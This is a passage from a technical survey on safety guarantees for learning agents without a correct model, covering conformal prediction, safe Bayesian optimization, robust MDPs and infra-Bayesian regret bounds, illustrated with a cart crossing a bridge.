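The condition of Muehlebach and colleagues fails in this example, since model B is closer to the truth in a gale. But meeting the condition wouldn't make the cart safe. If the true chance of a fall in a gale were 0.2, model A would be closest in both kinds of weather, by margins of 0.49 and 0.11, but crossing in a gale would still be twice as risky as the checker allows.

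Designers can turn a relative guarantee into an absolute one by adding a premise about the comparison policy. Suppose the cost counts only falls, and they know that the comparison policy causes a fall on at most 1% of mornings. If they can also bound the total planning and model error by 0.005, the learned policy causes a fall on at most 1.5% of mornings. The 1% figure and the error bound are both claims about the real bridge, and bounding the model error raises the same difficulty as finding ε, though for an average error instead of a worst case.

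Even then, the conclusion is about an average over mornings, so it has the same weakness as a regret bound. The fall rate can be 1.5% even if the risk is more than 0.1 on nearly 15% of mornings, as long as the other mornings are almost free of risk.

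## Prediction sets that hold on average without a correct model

An agnostic guarantee compares a learned model with other candidate models but doesn't provide a set that contains the truth. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed in the early 2000s, produces a set that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the model is badly wrong. But the 90% is an average, either over random data or over time, and may not hold for the action the agent is about to take.

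### From past errors to a prediction set

Suppose a model predicts how many centimetres the cart will drift sideways at a given speed. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used form of conformal prediction, puts error bars around the predicted drift.

1. Record 99 crossings that played no part in fitting the model.
2. Score each crossing by the size of the model's error.
3. For 90% coverage, take the 90th smallest error and call it q. With n errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the rule is to take the error with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
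4. For the next crossing, the prediction set is the model's prediction plus or minus q.

If q is 2 and the model predicts a drift of 3, the set runs from 1 to 5.

The method assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) gives the short proof of coverage, which for the cart goes as follows.

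1. Add the next crossing's error to the 99 recorded ones, which makes 100 errors.
2. By exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
3. So with probability 0.9, its rank is 90 or lower.
4. In that case it is no larger than q, and the set contains the true drift.

The proof doesn't mention the true dynamics or require the model to be accurate, so realizability is not needed.

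The 90% is also an average over the recorded crossings, so the true coverage for a particular batch of 99 typically differs from it by about 3 percentage points. Very small miss rates require a lot of data, because the rank in step 3 must not exceed n. A miss rate of 0.1 requires at least 9 recorded errors, and a miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999. With fewer recorded errors, the set has to contain every possible outcome.

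### A wrong model makes the set wider

Suppose the cart's true drift is 8 × (speed − 1) centimetres plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second. With plenty of data, a correct model gives a set that extends about 1.6 centimetres on either side of its prediction.

A model that always predicts zero drift has larger errors, so its set is wider, at about ±4.0 centimetres. Both sets contain the drift 90% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that a poor model widens the set without reducing its coverage, although the set can become too wide to be useful.

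However, how often the useless model's set misses depends heavily on speed. At a speed of 1, the drift is almost never outside the set. At 1.5, the average drift is 4 centimetres, which is the edge of the set, so the drift falls outside it half the time. If a drift of more than 4 centimetres is unsafe, a checker that relied on this set would approve every speed, including 1.5.

### Why an agent's own data are not exchangeable

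If going faster earns more, an untrusted proposer will choose a speed of 1.5 every time, and coverage will fall from 90% to 50%. The recorded crossings were spread over many speeds, but the new ones all happen at one speed, so the order of the data now matters. Step 2 of the proof fails because the new error is likely to be among the largest.

Exchangeability also fails because each state depends on the one before, the agent changes its policy as it learns, and the bridge may wear out. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) puts conformal intervals around a learned model of the dynamics, and notes that the standard method needs adapting for time series because they break exchangeability.

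If the choice of actions has changed but the drift at a given speed still follows the same distribution as before, the designer can correct for the change by giving more weight to recorded crossings that resemble the new ones. For an agent that spreads its speeds evenly between 1.4 and 1.5, only the crossings in that range would count, about ten of the original 99. This restores 90% coverage on average over that range. The designer must know how likely the agent is to choose each speed.

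Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss of coverage in general. Each recorded error i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the method takes a weighted quantile. The coverage is then at least

1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + Σ wⱼ).

The term dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the errors before and after swapping the new crossing with recorded crossing i. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the coverage guarantee is not weakened. If the crossings are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the two crossings.

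Suppose the distribution changes by at most 0.0001 per crossing. With 1,000 equally weighted crossings, the loss of coverage is at most 0.1, so the coverage is at least 80%. If each crossing instead counts for 1% less than the one after it, the loss is at most 2 × 0.0001/0.01 = 0.02, and the coverage is at least 88%.

An abrupt change is much worse. If a plank snapped k crossings ago, the loss with the same weights is at most 0.99ᵏ. This bound is 1 for the first crossing after the plank snaps, which gives no guarantee, and falls to 0.05 after 300 crossings.

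Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is meaningless if it is very large, and that nobody can guarantee coverage for a new distribution that has nothing in common with the old one. The distances dᵢ are unknown, so a proof-checking agent would need a trusted premise about how fast the environment changes, like the rate limit for the worn bridge. Barber and colleagues also note that the loss adds to α. If α is one in a million, a loss of 0.02 makes the permitted miss rate about 20,000 times larger.

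Their experiments used a target of 90% and compared equal weights with weights that decline by 1% per step:

| Data | Equal weights | Declining weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with two abrupt changes | 83.5% | 88.4% |
| Simulation with gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| Australian electricity transfers | 85.2% | 89.0% |
| The same electricity data in random order | 89.9% | 90.8% |

The last row is a control, in which shuffling makes the data exchangeable and restores the coverage. In another experiment, they used counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the Democratic vote in the rest of the country at the 2020 US presidential election. Standard conformal prediction covered only 74.3% of the results.

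### Adjusting the level after every miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumptions about the data altogether. Their method makes the next set larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success. It uses a level αₜ in place of the fixed miss rate α, and updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. A lower level gives a larger set. Below 0 the set contains every outcome, and above 1 it is empty.

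The proof of the guarantee needs only two observations.

1. The level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Once it is below 0, the set contains everything and can't miss, so the level rises. Once it is above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls.
2. Adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the number of misses differs from αT by exactly (α₁ − α_{T+1})/γ, where α₁ is the initial level.

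It follows that the average miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With an initial level of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.905/50, or about 0.018. The method will therefore miss between 819 and 1,181 times, whatever the data. A tighter upper limit is 1,021, because the level starts only 0.1 above the point where misses become impossible.

The guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, the bridge is worn, a variable is hidden, or the proposer chooses its actions to cause misses. It requires only that the agent finds out after each round whether the set missed. The agent can't always find this out. For example, a cart that waits doesn't learn how far it would have drifted.

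Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. With the level fixed at 0.1, coverage for some stocks fell far below 90% for long periods, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over windows of 500 trading days, stayed close to 90% for all 12.

### Sets that contain everything or nothing

A method can meet a long-run coverage target without learning anything. For 90% coverage, it can output the set of all outcomes for nine rounds, then the empty set for one, and repeat. It misses exactly one round in ten, but its sets contain no information about the bridge.

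Suppose a proof-checking agent uses these sets to decide when the cart crosses, and crosses only if every outcome in the set is safe. On nine mornings out of ten, the set includes falling into the water, so the cart waits. On the tenth, the set is empty, so it contains no unsafe outcome and the cart crosses. The sets contain the actual outcome on 90% of mornings, but on none of the mornings when the cart crosses. Rejecting empty sets is easy, but a very small set that misses the actual outcome would have the same effect. An agent that acts only when every outcome in the set is safe will tend to act when the set is too small.

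Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step size can come close to alternating in this way, though not deliberately. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a result for the easiest case, independent draws from one distribution, where the probability that the next set covers the outcome keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1, however long the method runs. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the distribution of the errors settles, this probability settles at 1 − α.

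Misses can also come in long runs. In the example with γ = 0.005, about 1,800 successes in a row raise the level from 0.1 to 1. The method can then miss more than 220 times in a row, which a cart would not survive, before its sets become large enough to contain everything. The overall miss rate is still only about 11%, well within the guarantee.

### Safe tuning with an allowance for unsafe trials

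SafeOpt, the algorithm that tunes a machine using Gaussian process bounds, is safe only if the designer knows the norm of the unknown function. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, remove this requirement by allowing a fixed share of the trials to be unsafe. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, chooses trials as SafeOpt does but adjusts the width of the error band, β, based on the number of unsafe trials so far.

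The deterministic version assumes that the machine reports its safety margin without noise. The algorithm tracks a quantity Δ, which rises after an unsafe trial and falls after a safe one:

Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + η(errₜ − a).

In this formula errₜ is 1 if the trial was unsafe, η is the step size, and a is a rate set slightly below the permitted share of unsafe trials. β is 0 when Δ is 0 or less, 0.67 when Δ is 0.5 and 1.96 when Δ is 0.95. When Δ reaches 1, β becomes infinite, and the algorithm may use only settings that the designer already knew to be safe. This keeps the share of unsafe trials in the whole run from exceeding the permitted share.

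The theorem is stated for any target above zero, which is slightly too broad. The first trial uses a finite β and can be unsafe, so the target must be at least one unsafe trial per run, or 2% for a run of 50.

As in adaptive conformal inference, earlier safe trials also let the algorithm tolerate more unsafe trials later. With 50 trials, a target of 30%, η = 2 and an initial Δ of 0, ten safe trials lower Δ to about −5.5. Five unsafe trials in a row can then follow before β becomes infinite. During the first four, β is 0, so the algorithm relies completely on its predictions.

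The probabilistic version allows for noisy measurements by counting a trial as unsafe if the measured margin is below a positive threshold instead of zero. With 25 trials, Gaussian noise and a required reliability of 90%, the threshold is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. The true share of unsafe trials is then within the target with probability at least 0.9. This version assumes that the noise is independent between trials and that the designer knows an upper bound on how often large errors occur.

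Zhang and colleagues compared the deterministic version with SafeOpt on an artificial safety function, averaging over 1,000 runs. The wrong kernel had a length-scale three times too long, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

| Setting | Unsafe trials, SafeOpt | Unsafe trials, SAFE-BOCP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct kernel and a large enough norm bound, 20 trials | 0% | Below its 10% target |
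| Wrong kernel, 20 trials | Above 10% | Below its 10% target |
| Wrong kernel, 50 trials | Above 30% at trial 25, below 30% later | Below its 30% target throughout |

SafeOpt is designed to avoid all unsafe trials, so with the wrong kernel it misses that target by a wide margin. But when its assumptions hold, it is a much better choice for a dangerous machine, because SAFE-BOCP may still use its allowance of unsafe trials. With noisy measurements and the wrong kernel, SafeOpt met the standard only when the noise was large, because more noise widens its error bands.

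Zhang and colleagues also tested the deterministic version on film recommendations, counting a film as "unsafe" if the user gives it fewer than 4 stars out of 5. The method suits this task because a user can tolerate a few bad films. It is less suitable for a cart that may fall off the bridge on 15 of its 50 trials. The algorithm can certify a trial as safe in advance only if it uses the settings already known to be safe.

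### Conformal sets for robots

Several teams have recently applied conformal prediction to robots with learned dynamics. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) uses weighted conformal prediction to bound a learned model's error as a function of the state and control input. A planner then keeps the robot far enough from obstacles to allow for these errors over several steps. In tests on a simple car model and a quadcopter with 12 state variables, this method was safer than using one fixed error bound, especially outside the training data.

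The guarantee allows for some difference between the calibration data and the states the robot visits. But weighting can't make up for missing data, so if the planner takes the robot to states unlike any in the calibration set, the designers have to assume a limit on how much the errors there differ from the calibration errors. Srinivasan and colleagues also analyse how coverage depends on the density of the data.

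Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation with Multi-Step Coverage Guarantees*, apply the online approach to a simulated quadcopter whose neural network keeps learning in flight. The quadcopter can't measure how fast its state is changing at each instant, so the method scores the combined effect of disturbances and learning errors over an interval. Coverage holds in the long run, and with a suitable controller this gives what they call "long-run safety". Like a regret bound, this guarantee doesn't establish that the next manoeuvre is safe.

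*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies conformal prediction to whole planning problems, in which a robot with an approximate model has to reach a goal and avoid obstacles. In the simplest version, the cart would drive 99 randomly chosen routes, and the designers would score each one by the largest distance between the planned and actual paths. If the next route is exchangeable with these, the whole drive stays within the 90th smallest of these distances from the plan with probability 0.9. Steps within a route can depend on each other in any way, because each route counts as a single data point. But the planner must not change in response to the results, and the next route must come from the same source as the others, which is not the case when an untrusted proposer picks it.

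### Why no method can promise coverage at every speed

No method can give the ideal guarantee, 90% coverage at each individual speed without any assumptions about the bridge, unless its prediction sets are useless. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) discusses results by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that show this. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, which we can apply to the cart.

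1. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage at every speed on every possible bridge. Take an ordinary bridge, a speed of 1.3 and an absurd drift of 1,000 centimetres.
2. Imagine a second bridge with the same data, except that a tiny fraction of the crossings take place at exactly 1.3 and have a drift of 1,000.
3. On the ordinary bridge, speeds vary continuously, so the chance of a crossing at exactly 1.3 is zero. On the second bridge, a crossing at exactly 1.3 therefore always has a drift of 1,000, and the set for that speed must contain 1,000 with probability at least 0.9.
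4. If the fraction is small enough, the recorded data will almost certainly contain none of these crossings. The method can't tell the two bridges apart, so on the ordinary bridge its set for 1.3 must also contain 1,000 with probability at least 0.9.

The same argument works for any drift and any speed, so the set is infinitely long at least 90% of the time, even on a smooth bridge, because the guarantee must also hold for bridges that aren't smooth. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the average or median outcome at each input, so a guarantee about the *average* drift at 1.3 faces the same difficulty.

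A weaker requirement doesn't help much. Suppose a method has to cover 95% of outcomes in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A set with 99.5% overall coverage meets this requirement, because even if all of its misses fell in one such group, they would be at most 5% of that group. The 2019 paper proves that no method can do essentially better than this crude solution.

If there are only a few situations, however, designers can calibrate a separate set for each. They could, for example, keep one list of errors for calm mornings and another for gales, which would guarantee 90% coverage in each kind of weather if the data are exchangeable. If gales occur on 1% of mornings, collecting the minimum of 9 gale crossings for 90% coverage takes about 900 mornings, and collecting the 99 needed for 99% coverage takes about 9,900.

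The impossibility result applies only to methods that assume nothing about how outcomes vary with speed. A slope limit like LoSBO's rules out the second bridge because it prevents the drift from jumping to 1,000 at a single speed. So a useful guarantee for an untried action requires an assumption about the dynamics, which conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

### Which claim a proof checker could use

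"90% coverage" can mean three different things. The sets may cover 90% of outcomes on average over time, a new set may cover its outcome with probability 0.9 over random data, or a set may cover its outcome with probability 0.9 given the particular state and action.

| Method | What has to be true | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Exchangeable data | Random data |
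| Weighted sets (Barber and colleagues) | A limit on how much the distribution has changed | Random data, with some loss |
| Model-error bounds (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Calibration errors similar to those on the planned path | Random data, with an allowance for drift |
| Adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès) | The agent observes every miss | Average over time |
| SAFE-BOCP (Zhang and colleagues) | Some settings known to be safe, and noise that is absent or has a known bound | Average over time, counting unsafe trials |
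| Adaptive quadcopter control (Cherenson and Panagou) | Feedback on the combined error during flight | Average over time |
| A separate set for each state and action | A short list of states and actions, with exchangeable data for each | This state and action |

Even the guarantee in the last row holds only for the state as the designers define it. If the state omits ice, the guarantee holds only on average over dry and icy crossings.

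The claim about random data supports a limited conclusion about a single decision. Suppose the cart crosses only if every outcome in a 90% set is safe, and this morning's proposed crossing is exchangeable with the recorded ones. Crossing can then harm the cart only if the set misses the actual outcome, so the probability that the cart crosses *and* is harmed is at most 0.1. The probability of harm *given* that it crosses can be much higher, up to 0.1 divided by the probability that it crosses. For example, a cart that crosses on one morning in five could be harmed on half of its crossings.

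If the designers know that the cart crosses on at least one morning in five, they can choose a miss rate of 0.02. The probability of harm given a crossing is then at most 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, which meets the checker's limit on average over the mornings when the cart crosses. If one in ten of those mornings has a gale, the cart could still be harmed every time it crosses in a gale.

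## Models that describe only part of the environment

Conformal prediction gives the cart a useful prediction set for gales only if the cart has already crossed in enough gales. A designer without that data can use a partial hypothesis, which specifies some features of the environment, leaves the rest open, and so describes a set of possible environments. An example is "on calm mornings the chance of a fall is 0.01, and in a gale it could be anything".

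In the example from the section on agnostic methods, the cart had two complete models of the bridge. Both were wrong, and using the better-fitting one led the cart to cross in gales. This partial hypothesis is true in that example, and a cart that plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows follows the ideal policy, crossing when it is calm and waiting in a gale.

### Planning for the worst member of a set

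Operations researchers worked out how to plan with such sets two decades ago. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, gave each state and action a set P(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) studied the same kind of problem because optimal policies can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which engineers often estimate poorly. The result is a robust Markov decision process. With rewards r and discount factor γ, the best guaranteed value V satisfies

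V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

For each action, the planner finds the distribution that gives the lowest value, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. Iyengar proved that the main results for ordinary planning still hold if the sets of distributions are "rectangular", meaning that an imagined adversary can choose the distribution for each state and action separately.

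Schnitzer and colleagues do a similar calculation, but they use the set to represent uncertainty about a single fixed model, whereas here the dynamics may follow a different member of the set at every visit. With rectangular sets, the worst distribution for a given state and action is the same each time, so an adversary gains nothing by switching. The guaranteed value therefore also holds for changing dynamics, as long as they stay within the sets.

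Rectangular sets can be too pessimistic. Suppose a west wind gives the cart a 0.01 chance of falling on the way out and 0.05 on the way back, and an east wind does the reverse. A round trip has a risk of about 0.06 in either wind. A rectangular set allows a risk of 0.05 in both directions, or nearly 0.10 in total, so a checker with a limit of 0.08 would reject the trip. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* calls plans made with rectangular sets potentially "highly conservative", but notes that planning with general sets is intractable. It studies a compromise in which the transition probabilities depend linearly on shared factors, like the rover's two satellite channels in the first section.

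### Infra-Bayesianism

A planner has to be given the sets, while infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent could learn which sets are right. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, set it out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They argue that an agent can't have an exact model of the world, because the world contains the agent and perhaps other agents more complex than it is. But the world may still have simple properties that the agent can learn and exploit.

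A hypothesis h assigns to each action x a closed convex set h(x) of probability distributions over outcomes, called a credal set. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. If the only outcomes are falling and not falling, a credal set is just an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. The value of an action is its worst-case expected reward,

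v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)],

where y is the outcome. The best action is the one with the highest v_h(x), and this highest value, V_h, is what the hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy and Appel call the imagined opponent who picks the worst distribution "Murphy".

If h* is the true hypothesis, the regret after T rounds is

T · V_{h*} − (expected total reward).

Regret here compares the learner with an agent that knows the true partial hypothesis but not what the environment will do within it. This standard is easier to meet than matching the best policy for the actual environment. If gales are in fact harmless, a cart that always waits in them earns less than one that keeps going, but the difference doesn't count as regret under the partial hypothesis above.

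Several partial hypotheses can be true at once. If the chance of a fall is always 0.01, then "at most 0.05" and "anything from 0 to 1" are also true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that a learner with low regret for every hypothesis in its class earns, on average, at least roughly the best reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. So adding a vague hypothesis to the class needn't make the learner cautious, whereas a broad catch-all model did make Fulton and Platzer's learner cautious.

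### A sequence with a rule for half its bits

Kosoy explained the idea on the podcast AXRP (2021) with a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. The partial hypothesis contains every distribution under which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0, so it is true whatever the odd-numbered bits are.

A complete model has to give probabilities for the odd bits too. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence it predicts badly by setting each odd bit to whichever value the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then gives the first 20 odd bits a combined probability of at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. An environment could produce such a sequence by running the predictor and choosing the less probable value each time, as a rival agent might. A Bayesian average over a finite list of computable predictors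 is itself a computable predictor, so the same construction works against it.

Errors about the odd bits can also spoil predictions of the even ones. Suppose a Bayesian learner has two models:

| Model | Chance that an even bit is 0 | Chance that an odd bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the odd bits all happen to be 1, each pair of bits has probability 0.5 under model A and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under model B. After 20 pairs, a learner that initially gave the two models equal probability favours B by about 15,500 to 1. It still gives each even bit a 10% chance of being 1, although model A had the right rule for the even bits. A designer could prevent this by modelling the even and odd bits separately, but would have to know in advance to divide them that way.

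In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), host Daniel Filan asks what an agent would lose by averaging over the convex set. Suppose the average treats each odd bit as a fair coin toss, and someone offers a bet that wins 1.10 if the next odd bit is 1 and loses 1 if it is 0. The averaging agent expects to gain 0.05, so it accepts. If every odd bit is 0, it loses every time and never learns, because under its model, earlier odd bits carry no information about the next. An agent that considers the worst case declines the bet and avoids these losses, but it also misses a steady profit if every odd bit is 1, unless its class includes a hypothesis with that rule.

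### Updating on an observation

An agent with a credal set can't simply update every distribution in it. Kosoy and Appel give an example in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

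If the agent doesn't randomise, its best plan is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Naming the side that came up guarantees only 0.25. But once the coin has landed heads, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent that has only updated the distributions has no reason to follow its plan.

The solution is to remember what the plan would have contributed if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 in one environment and 0.25 in the other. With these amounts included, saying "tails" again guarantees 0.5 and saying "heads" guarantees 0.25. The full theory therefore adds terms like these to the members of its sets.

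### What the regret bounds require

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2025) proves a regret bound for problems without a state. In one of her examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The expected total number of trips is an unknown constant, but the split between beach and cinema varies unpredictably and may depend on the lights. The hypothesis fixes the expected total and leaves the split open. In the worst case, everyone drives through the intersection with the longer wait, so the city can do no better than to give both intersections the same timings.

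The theorem has four main conditions.

- Each hypothesis restricts only the *expected* outcome.
- It does so through linear equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equals 0.6".
- The equations depend linearly on the unknown parameters.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply with it.

Ignoring logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with time, the regret after N rounds is then at most of order

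R · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N / S.

D_Z is the dimension of the parameter space and D_W is the number of equations. S is small if the solutions of the equations come close to touching only the edge of the set of possible outcomes. R is similar to a condition number, which measures how much a calculation can magnify errors. Kosoy's thesis shows that every bound of this kind must depend on both R and S.

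In another of her examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's doses every month. Two symptoms depend on the doses in a partly known way, and a third is unpredictable. Kosoy calculates that S = 1, R is at most 12, D_Z = 10 and D_W = 5, so her bound on regret over N months is about 4,600√N. If the monthly reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible regret is N, and the bound falls below this only after 21 million months, or 1.8 million years, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Appel and Kosoy's later bound for similar problems reduces D_Z² to D_Z, which lowers the figure to about 24,000 years. Both bounds show how regret grows, but neither guarantees anything useful within a patient's lifetime. In a post on the thesis, *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, Kosoy describes the thesis as a toy-model test of whether learning in this framework needs an impossible amount of data.

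The second condition excludes many natural safety hypotheses, such as "the chance of a fall is at most 0.1", because they are inequalities. Kosoy reports that simple problems with an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. Learning can also be slow when each hypothesis specifies rewards only to within a margin, as in the needle-in-a-haystack problem for linear models.

Appel and Kosoy allow inequalities in finite environments. They consider a robust Markov decision process with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps that all start from the same state. If a true hypothesis limits the total reward per episode to about 1 in at least one environment that it allows, the regret after T episodes is at most of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms. This bound falls below T after about 5,400 episodes with 3 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, and after 100 billion episodes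 with 100 states, 10 actions and 100 steps.

Their general method for learning from a finite list of hypotheses works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits on average if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions fall outside the set it allows. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, so nobody can profit forever. With k hypotheses, the market's total error relative to a true hypothesis is at most ln(2k/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the bound is 12.2 for a run of any length. Like a regret bound, this limits only the total error, and the error in a single round can be as large as 1.

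### The assumption that remains

Kosoy told the AXRP podcast that infra-Bayesianism explains what happens when we drop the realizability assumption, but the claims in the later papers are more modest. Appel and Kosoy write that the assumption becomes "much weaker and more realistic". Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, state that the hypothesis class must still contain a true hypothesis.

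It is sometimes easy to guarantee that the class contains a true hypothesis. In Appel and Kosoy's finite environments, the class includes a hypothesis that allows every next state and every reward, so it is true of any environment with those states and actions. But this hypothesis doesn't guarantee any reward, so a learner that gets no reward has no regret relative to it. As with the catch-all models for Fulton and Platzer's learner, the hard part is finding a true hypothesis that also rules out enough bad outcomes.

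The hidden ice on the footbridge shows how much weaker the assumption is. No fixed table of transition probabilities described both dry and icy crossings, but the hypothesis "the chance of slipping is between 0.02 and 0.30" is true regardless of how long the ice lasts or how the cart chooses its crossings. The cart has to plan for a 0.30 chance of slipping every time, but it doesn't need to model the ice.

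Partial hypotheses also suit models that are accurate in some places and useless in others. Appel and Kosoy criticise regret bounds with a misspecification term because such bounds typically require a good approximation everywhere, whereas realistic approximations are often good only in particular regions. A model of the cart that is exact in the middle of the bridge and badly wrong near the edge has a large worst-case error ε. If the designer removes the model's predictions near the edge and allows any outcome there, it becomes a true partial hypothesis.

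The fixed part still always has to be correct. In Appel and Kosoy's definition, a hypothesis is true only if the environment's distribution lies in the set for every action after every possible history. The environment may change in any way within the set, but if a plank snaps and the chance of a fall on calm mornings rises from 0.01 to 0.2, the hypothesis is false. "Exactly 0.01" was probably false even before the plank snapped. "At most 0.05" is more likely to be true but guarantees less, so the designer has to trade the strength of the guarantee against the chance that the hypothesis is true.

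### What a proof checker could use

A partial hypothesis can support a proof that a single action is safe. If we trust the premise that the risk of crossing is at most 0.05 on calm mornings, and this morning is calm, then crossing is within a risk limit of 0.1, even if the risk changes daily. The three-step inference also works with a confidence set of partial hypotheses, as long as the action is safe under every distribution that any of them allows. Kosoy's algorithm maintains such a confidence set, which contains the true hypothesis with high probability if her assumptions hold.

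A vague hypothesis in the class, such as "anything at any time", prevents the checker from ever approving a crossing, just as a catch-all model does, because no data can rule it out. A learner that minimises regret acts on a more specific hypothesis, such as "at most 0.05 on calm mornings", until the data contradict it. A checker that did the same would have to trust that hypothesis, but a long run of safe crossings doesn't prove that an environment that can change will stay within the 0.05 limit.

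Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm creates a different problem because it starts with a very small ellipsoid of average outcomes it considers possible, and enlarges it when an observed average falls outside. With high probability, everything in the ellipsoid is close to something that the true hypothesis allows. But the ellipsoid may leave out other outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, because the environment may never have produced them. Kosoy and Pathak note that the learner doesn't need to know about options that the environment never uses. That is correct when the goal is to limit regret, but a safety checker that treated the ellipsoid as complete would miss dangers that haven't yet occurred.

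### How hard the calculations are

Neither Kosoy's bound nor Appel and Kosoy's comes with an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak found the first efficient algorithm for a special case of Kosoy's linear problems, in which the actions and outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and the set of solutions to the equations is never close to tangent to the outcome ball. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds T. Its regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithms, and no algorithm can achieve a smaller order.

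They also show that small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of probability distributions over a finite list. A simplex is the natural choice for a cart that ends up on the near side, on the far side or in the water. The result concerns how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem, so three outcomes are no obstacle in practice, but thousands could be.

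In that case, planning is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which learning is hard even though planning is easy, so a fast planner isn't always enough.

### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

All of these regret bounds assume that the learner can try actions without doing permanent harm. In a bandit problem, a bad action does harm for only one round, and in Appel and Kosoy's finite environments the harm lasts at most one episode. A cart that falls into a deep river may lose every later round as well. Infra-Bayesian researchers call this a trap, and the introduction *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers traps alongside regret and learnability.

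Regret bounds fail in environments with traps, even when one of the learner's models is exactly right. Suppose a learner drives a cart and can cross either of two bridges, one sound and one rotten. Each crossing of the sound bridge earns a reward of 1, and the first crossing of the rotten one destroys the cart. The learner has two models, "north is sound" and "south is sound", and can find out which is right only by crossing a bridge.

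1. Someone who knows the right model earns T over T days.
2. Until its first crossing, the learner sees the same things under both models, so its chances of trying north first, trying south first or never crossing are the same under both. Call them n, s and w, with n + s + w = 1.
3. If north is sound, the learner earns nothing when it tries south first or never crosses, so its expected regret is at least (s + w)T.
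4. If south is sound, its expected regret is at least (n + w)T.
5. These two add up to (1 + w)T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more.

Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per day shrinks to zero. Making the hypotheses less specific doesn't help, because the learner still has to find out which bridge is sound.

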